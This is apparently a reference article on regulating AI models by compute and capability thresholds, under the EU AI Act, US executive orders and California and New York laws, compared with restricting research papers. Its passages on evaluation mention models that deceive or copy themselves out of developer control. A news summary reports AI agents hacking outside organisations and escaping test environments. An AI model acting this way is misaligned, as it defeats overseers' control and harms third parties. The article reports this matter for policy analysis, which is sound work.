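# Regulating trained AI models by compute and capability thresholds instead of restricting research papers

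## Why research papers are hard to restrict, and what a model threshold changes

Threshold-based regulation attaches legal duties to a trained AI model once it passes a set threshold. The threshold may be the amount of computation the developer used to train it, as in the European Union's AI Act, or a measured level of ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, as in a recent United States executive order. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer has tuned by running text, images or other data through a program. Every such model draws on published research papers and code that explain how to build one.

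A government worried about dangerous AI could restrict research papers or trained models. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups considered withholding risky papers, but they produced only open questions, one company's release policy and a set of voluntary recommendations. Laws have since regulated models instead. Experts disagree about how much this achieves. Some think a model threshold solves enough of the problem to be worth having, some think it only shifts the problem elsewhere, and others think some limits on research are also needed.

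### The scoping problem

The problem is how to write a rule whose scope includes what is dangerous and nothing else. A rule with good scope passes four tests.

- It catches most of what is dangerous.
- It spares most harmless work.
- Officials can apply it before harm occurs.
- It stays valid as the technology changes.

The four tests are this reference's own and don't come from any statute or paper. A rule that does better on one test can do worse on another. For example, a ban on all machine learning papers would cover all the harmful research but also all the harmless research.

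Machine learning papers are hard to restrict because so many of them describe methods that aren't tied to a particular use. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The transformer is a type of neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its weights. The paper's subject was machine translation. Its best model scored 28.4 from English into German on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones, more than 2 points above any earlier system. Training took three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

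The core of the design is attention, an operation that lets the network relate every word in a sentence to every other. For each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key, the whole operation is

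Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax is the function that converts scores into weights. Nothing here refers to German, or to language at all. The rows of the matrices can just as well stand for patches of an image or lines of computer code. Vaswani and colleagues knew that the method was general: they also tried it on parsing English grammar, and they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. They did not discuss misuse. The design went on to become the basis of OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models, and so of systems that can write poems, software and phishing emails alike.

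A reviewer with the power to block "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017 would have struggled to find a workable rule for doing so. The paper introduced the transformer as a design for translation, so a rule about dangerous subjects, such as hacking or weapons design, would not have covered it. A rule broad enough to cover it, such as one on general improvements in sequence modelling, would also have blocked rival designs and much of the rest of the field. A list of sensitive methods would have gone out of date. In early 2017 it would have included recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the state of the art, but not the transformer that succeeded them. The reviewer would also have had to decide before any harmful use existed, which means forecasting years of other people's work from a table of translation scores.

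### Attempts at restraint, 2018 to 2021

Some research is easier to classify by risk. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which could easily be used for fraud. The report also discusses pre-publication risk assessment, which was already practiced in computer security and biotechnology. Before releasing a result, researchers would consider what might happen if the capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish.

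Brundage and colleagues suggested studying the idea but did not propose a rule, and they asked whether it might be premature. Their open questions included the scoping problem, which is whether anyone can tell in advance and with confidence which capabilities invite abuse. They thought limits on the spread of code would probably not fully succeed on their own, because compliance would be imperfect and a well-funded adversary could turn to espionage.

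Two other points in the report look more important now than they may have at the time. The first is that openness comes in degrees, from a vague description through pseudocode and source code to a trained model with tutorials. The less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to reproduce the result. The second is a suggestion that governments might monitor computing hardware, as fissile material is monitored under nuclear agreements. Monitoring hardware is different from setting a compute threshold, but it already treats computation as something an authority could count.

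A year later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model able to write coherent paragraphs, and declined to release the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, sets out the timetable. The company released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. At the start it withheld the three larger models and the training data, but it published the paper describing the work on the first day. So even in this famous case of caution about publishing, OpenAI mostly held back trained models.

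Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking with researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their version in August 2019, about three months before OpenAI released the full model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that it could. They wrote that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy once the method had been described and a small model released, because motivated people could replicate the rest.

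The evidence does not settle whether the nine-month delay did any good. OpenAI's monitoring of public forums found discussion of misuse but no direct misuse, which could equally mean that the delay gave people time to prepare or that there was little to fear. The monitoring would also have missed planning by state-backed groups, which OpenAI rated as the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse, because they do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication.

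People arguing over GPT-2 borrowed heavily from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw normally publish it after giving the vendor time to fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that practice carries over to AI by comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. An attacker gains only if he can use the knowledge and could not have got it another way. A paper therefore gives the most help to attackers who are skilled enough to apply the idea but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the paper, a remedy exists, and spreading that remedy is practical.

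Software is relatively easy to defend because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and push it to every user automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a case in which criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Automatic detection is of limited help, because attackers can train a generator to evade the detector and because screening for fake voices could mean surveillance of ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that the security value of publishing AI research would be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

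Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is the most careful one for restraint from the period, but it is narrow. They left out every benefit of open science other than security, and they said their framework should be only one input to a decision about publishing. Their argument also gives little help in deciding which papers to restrict. They advised researchers to judge the whole family of methods a paper contributes to, since the paper's present weaknesses may not last. For example, critics had called GPT-2 harmless because its text was hard to steer, but later models had already begun to remove that weakness. Looking ahead in this way is sound, but it makes dangerous work harder to separate from harmless work, because a wider family contains more that is harmless. For the transformer, the family would now include most of language modelling.

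In May 2021, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations for responsible publication. It looked to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which have norms and procedures for high-risk research. The comparison is helpful, but as Brundage and colleagues had noted, very few biotechnology papers are restricted, so restricting them hardly affects the rest of the field. Research on general-purpose AI methods has no such small, recognisable set of papers to restrict. Nobody had a legal duty to follow the recommendations.

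### The trained model as the point of control

By this time some proposals already concerned models more than papers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) included a plan for a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who got early access to a new model, so that auditors did not depend on the developer's goodwill. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) But developers can lose control of models too. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

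Two papers from 2023 made the model itself a serious target for regulation. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing whether models have capabilities sufficient for extreme harm and whether they are inclined to use them harmfully. Extreme harm meant something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper's nine dangerous capabilities include cyberattack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and the ability of a model to copy itself out of its developer's control. A bad enough test result should lead the developer to delay a planned training run, pause one in progress, or keep the finished model off the market.

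In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed regulating such models through public standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. The rules would cover frontier models, which they defined as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" because many of the safeguards have to begin before anyone knows what the model can do. As an initial way to find candidates, they suggested looking at models trained with more than some very large amount of computation. They acknowledged that their definition was not precise enough for regulation, and that the scope would eventually have to depend on more than compute because better data and algorithms can also produce leading models.

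Neither *Frontier AI Regulation* nor the 2023 paper on evaluation justifies rules for models as a replacement for limits on publication, although some of the same people worked on both subjects. Shevlane and Dafoe worked on both the 2020 analysis of publishing and the 2023 paper, and Brundage and Avin co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with Anderljung and others. Anderljung and colleagues argue from three properties of models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a deployed model is hard to protect against misuse, and models spread fast. Shevlane and colleagues begin from the fact that a developer can produce a dangerous capability without looking for it. The new proposals avoid much of the difficulty of restricting papers, but that seems to be a result of their focus on models, not part of a plan to replace the earlier proposals.

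### Counting training compute

The suggestion of a line in computation needs a unit. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations that went into training it. For language models engineers use a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and adds 4.

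Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the training time by the number of processors and the speed of each, as Vaswani and colleagues did in 2017. For their larger model, this gives about 302,000 seconds × 8 processors × 9.5 trillion operations a second, or 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula gives a similar figure, about 1.9 × 10^19, from 213 million parameters and some 15 billion tokens. The closeness is partly luck, because the formula overcounts for translation models, in which the words of the source sentence pass through only part of the network. Estimates like these can be off by a small factor, but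 the error matters only for models close to a threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B therefore took about 1.6 million times as much computation as the model in the 2017 paper. Both use the same basic idea, so a rule about the idea has to treat them alike. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP separates them without anyone having to judge the idea. It also allows earlier action, because a developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts and can estimate how much computation a run will use months before there is a model to release or misuse.

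The advantage of a compute threshold depends on dangerous models being expensive to train. Two master's students could reproduce GPT-2, and a threshold high enough to spare ordinary research would not have stopped them. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly wrote that published weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model themselves. A threshold leaves papers in circulation, and if methods improve until a dangerous model can be trained on a modest budget, the threshold will be too high. A compute threshold clearly does better than a filter on papers at sparing harmless work and acting early, but whether it catches dangerous models, and for how long, is an empirical question.

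### Triggers, duties and two sorts of line

A threshold triggers a legal duty. The duty is what the developer must then do, such as notify a regulator, test the model, secure the weights or report accidents. People often confuse the two when they argue about thresholds. A low threshold with a light duty, such as a short notification, may burden a field less than a high threshold that requires a licence. Crossing a threshold also does not establish that a model is dangerous. In the scheme of Anderljung and colleagues, a very large training run is a reason to look closely, and the risk assessment that follows determines whether and how the developer may deploy the model.

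A compute threshold depends on the number of operations used to train a model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit software flaws at a given level of difficulty. This is much closer to what people fear, and it would cover a small model with a dangerous skill while exempting a huge but harmless one. However, somebody has to build a test, run it properly and defend the result, and there must be a model to test. Shevlane and colleagues would ease this last difficulty by testing smaller models before a big training run and repeating the tests at intervals during it, but results from a smaller model can only forecast what the larger one will do.

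A compute threshold usually requires developers of very large models to test what those models can do, while a capability threshold uses the test results to decide whether regulation applies. A law can use both in sequence, with compute determining who has to test and the results determining who has to do more. A mistake in the first step then matters a great deal, because no one is required to test a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

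## How EU and US law set thresholds for models

The EU's AI Act uses compute first and then capability. It presumes that a model trained with a large amount of compute is among the most capable, and the developer or the regulator can then argue from what the model can do. The US federal government has tried the two separately, with a compute-based reporting rule from 2023 to 2025 and, since June 2026, a voluntary scheme based on a classified test of cyber skill. California and New York combine a compute threshold with the developer's revenue.

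The EU and US compute thresholds differ enough that a model can exceed one but not the other. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below the 10^26 operations that US rules have used.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and for the models inside them. Its rules for models cover only general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

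The definition does not specify how general a model must be. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has sole power to enforce these rules. In July 2025 it offered a working criterion in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. The Commission thought it infeasible to list every ability that makes a model general, and it wanted a criterion that small firms could check easily. It called compute an imperfect proxy and left open the use of benchmarks later.

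The 10^23 FLOP figure goes back to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches it after 1.7 trillion tokens.

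A model is general-purpose if it meets the Act's definition, and the 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indicator. The Commission's examples include a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, which meets the indicator because it produces text but is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. They also include models for playing chess or forecasting the weather, which don't meet the indicator at any size because they generate neither language nor pictures. An unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose, so its developer can't rely on the number alone.

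The Commission set its compute threshold partly by considering who was training models of that size and why, though the threshold applies to everyone. Its consultation draft had a different figure, and its reference list at the time included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models purely for research. The Commission decided that these models did not represent what the Act should cover, and changed the threshold accordingly.

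The provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company or body that puts it on the EU market under its own name, has fairly light duties. It must write technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Companies that modify someone else's model can become providers too, and the Commission set a separate compute threshold for them.

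### The presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act ties this label to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative to other models. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may be ordinary two years later, and the Commission expects the required level of capability to rise.

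EU law sets a capability threshold and treats compute as evidence that a model has passed it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the law as amended up to July 2026, sets out two ways a model can qualify. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if appropriate tools and methods, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities until someone shows otherwise.

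The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition or after the provider learns that it will, so the procedure can begin before the model exists. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before they start a large training run.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The company should notify the Commission within two weeks of making this estimate, report the figure to two significant digits and explain how it was calculated. If the company planned to use 8 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. It would not have to notify the Commission, but it would have to keep counting compute through later training, since anything more than another 4 × 10^23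 FLOP would put the model over the threshold.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It bears the burden of proving that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risk, usually by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The guidelines suggest submitting benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, along with details of the design, the data and the tools the model will use. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a company with an inefficient 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP model has a plausible case, while one with a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model would need remarkable evidence.

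The European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. If a model has high-impact capabilities but refuses dangerous requests, the Commission still treats it as posing systemic risk and counts the refusals as part of how the provider manages that risk. This seems right for a threshold that triggers duties, because safeguards can fail or be removed, and the duties exist partly to find out whether they work.

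Contesting the label does not suspend the duties, so a provider cannot delay them with a weak objection. They apply from the moment the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments and tells the provider so. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that acceptance change substantially.

### Designation below the threshold

The presumption would miss a model that became dangerous on less compute. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps).

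In these cases the European Commission can designate a model on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The annex lists the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, evaluation results, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission has since pointed out that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer.

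The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons for one. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it but did not. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine for failing to notify.

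Designation makes the EU's scope wider than a single numerical threshold would, but it is slower. Someone has to notice the model and make the case for designating it, probably after the model is already in use. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission planned to leave rules on the designation criteria for later.

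The European Commission's official pages do not support claims on some websites that it has already designated particular models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names no designated model, and neither does the Commission's guidance for providers. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, so a designation should eventually appear there. The websites may be confusing designation with classification. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is classified as having systemic risk without any decision by the Commission.

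### Changing the figures

The EU's two compute figures have different legal standing. The 10^23 indicator appears only in guidelines, which don't bind providers or courts, and the Commission can revise it by publishing new ones. The 10^25 figure is in the Act. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block.

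Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The compute threshold had not changed in the version of the law consolidated in July 2026, although the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

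### What a provider must do, and who checks

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission treats risk assessment as continuous, beginning with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training in which a model acquires its general abilities, and lasting as long as the model is available.

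The European Commission is concerned about harms including cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, loss of human control over AI, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and those that decline to sign it must explain how they will comply by other means.

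According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market after that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 3.1 405B, a familiar example of a model above 10^25 FLOP, was released in July 2024, so its provider has about three years from release to meet the duties.

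For the first year, the Commission could advise but not punish. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand information, get access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

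The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

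These requests are an early stage of enforcement. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. The copyright requests also show how broad the lower tier is. More than 30 companies received one, but the Commission wrote in 2024 that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

### The EU's exemptions for research

The AI Act does not regulate papers. A team that invents a better form of attention can publish the equations and code without notifying anyone, even if the method later goes into a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The Act's duties apply to the company that places that model on the EU market.

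Two provisions of the EU AI Act protect research more directly. Article 2(6) exempts models, and their output, developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25 explains that the Act should respect the freedom of science and should not undermine research.

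The word "sole" limits the first exemption. The exemption covers a university that trains a large model to study how such models learn, but not a company that studies a model in order to sell it. The second exemption still covers much of the company's work until the launch. The latest revision of the law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not these two exemptions.

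For most models, the Act gives providers a reason to publish. A provider that releases a model's weights, its design and information on its use under a free and open-source licence does not have to write technical documentation or inform downstream businesses. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The licence has to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, so a research-only licence does not qualify. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, but even then the Act does not forbid publishing the weights.

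Article 2(8) exempts development activity before release from the Act, but some of the Act's duties begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission of a large training run in advance, and the Commission expects it to assess risks from the start of that run. The exemption and these duties are compatible if a company intends to sell the model, since it will then become a provider. They are harder to reconcile if the model stays inside the company. The guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service the company provides to others.

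Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If this kind of testing counts as exempt development, the harm came from a stage that legislators chose not to regulate.

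### The American reporting rule of 2023

The US government set a higher threshold than the EU and imposed a lighter duty. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the Department of Commerce if they were developing, or intended to develop, a powerful "dual-use foundation model". Their reports had to cover their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

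Until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations so that developers could not avoid reporting by switching number formats. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 2.6 times as much training compute to exceed the threshold.

A much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. One of the US government's main worries was that these models could be used to design pathogens, but they are usually far smaller than language models, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them all. The lower threshold was meant to improve the scope of the compute rule by taking the type of training data into account. The EU's indicator has no equivalent. A protein model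 that cannot generate text or images would probably fall outside it, however much compute was used to train it, like the weather models in the Commission's examples.

The order also covered hardware. Anyone with a cluster in one data centre that had a sufficiently fast network and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Officials could therefore have learned who was able to train a reportable model before anyone tried. Brundage, Avin and their colleagues had suggested monitoring computing hardware five years earlier.

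In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but did not finalize it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The thresholds had been in force for less than fifteen months, too short a time to judge how well they worked. The 10^26 figure outlasted the order because California adopted it in state law.

### A classified benchmark for cyber capability

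The next federal threshold has no compute figure. It is in the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* describes the order as a compromise after debate inside the administration. Trump had put off a signing planned for 21 May because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

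Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The order does not define the term further. Whether a model qualifies depends only on its performance on a test the public cannot see, regardless of its size.

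Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together. The access period may therefore end well before the public can use the model. The aim is to let the operators of hospitals, banks and utilities strengthen their defences first.

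The order expressly bars a mandatory scheme. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. It also doesn't mention research papers. On its face, then, a developer whose model crosses the threshold may cooperate but has no duty to. The order's firm obligations fall on the government, which must harden its own systems and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. As part of that work, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a binding directive to civilian agencies on 10 June.

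The framework has stayed secret. In early August, an official confirmed that the administration had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders still did not know.

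Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. Conner's full title describes it as a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process ran informally for its first eight weeks, without published criteria or fixed timelines, and that companies probably complied because resisting would have hurt them more. In the same period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a restricted two-week rollout.

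De Mooy's account of the companies' motives is an inference, but the Anthropic shutdown shows that the government can intervene without relying on the order's threshold. The government used export control, a separate legal power that doesn't depend on the classified benchmark or on the limits in section 3(c). Developers therefore can't tell from the order when the government might intervene.

The agency can raise or lower a secret threshold as models and defences change, without the delay of a delegated act, and developers cannot train a model to stay just under a score they do not know. But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold covers the right models, and a developer has to ask whether its own model is covered. De Mooy suggests that the government publish a compute or capability figure, so that developers know when to expect a review, and keep the tests themselves classified. Export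 controls on encryption worked this way for decades, with published limits on key length and secret methods of assessment. Her proposal would restore a public first step much like the EU's.

### State laws that add revenue

California kept the compute threshold that the federal government had dropped. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The law applies to developers once they start training such a model.

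The law classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

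Under California's law, revenue therefore determines how heavy the duties are for a developer that has already passed the compute threshold. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to report incidents but would not need to publish a framework. A company with $10 billion in revenue and only smaller models would have no duties. The case for using revenue rests on which companies can afford to comply and which do the riskiest work.

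SB 53 also applies to models before their release, but it is unclear whether the EU's law does. Under SB 53, large developers must assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models and send summaries to the state. SB 53 contains no rule on research papers.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, if the process cost more than $5 million. Distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the compute, so a compute threshold alone could miss capable models. Accredited universities were exempt for academic research.

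Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments, including a $500 million revenue threshold, that brought it closer to California's law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also includes the developer's revenue in its threshold.

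### Federal bills

Proposals in Congress would create federal duties where Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary participation. De Mooy describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 as an attempt to make up for the order's lack of accountability through transparency requirements, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Department of Commerce to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Other proposals include the FRONTIER Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a draft from Anthropic. None of these proposals binds developers until Congress passes it, so the enforceable American thresholds are in state law.

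The table compares the main instruments that governments have adopted.

| Instrument | Trigger | What it triggers | Status | Treatment of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Generality; indicator of 10^23 FLOP plus language, image or video output | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Exempts models solely for scientific research, and most pre-market development |
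| EU AI Act, systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Same dates; threshold under review | Same exemptions, but notification can come before training |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the Department of Commerce | In force October 2023 to January 2025 | No rule on papers |
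| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | In force since June 2026; framework unpublished as of October | No rule on papers; no licence for publishing models |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident and release reports; risk framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 | No rule on papers; covers risks from internal use |
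| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 2027 | 2025 text exempted academic research at accredited universities |

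## The case that model thresholds solve enough of the problem

Supporters of compute thresholds accept that training compute is poor evidence of whether a model is dangerous, but they think it is good enough for deciding which models to test. Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk but conclude that it is the best tool regulators have for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve attention.

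Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, reach much the same conclusion from a legal angle, but Heim co-wrote that article too, so the agreement isn't independent. Agreement from more sceptical writers is probably stronger evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several defects of compute as a metric and concludes that thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an inexpensive initial screen. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, thinks regulation must extend to how people run models after training, but he keeps the threshold as a first screen.

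### A filter in two stages

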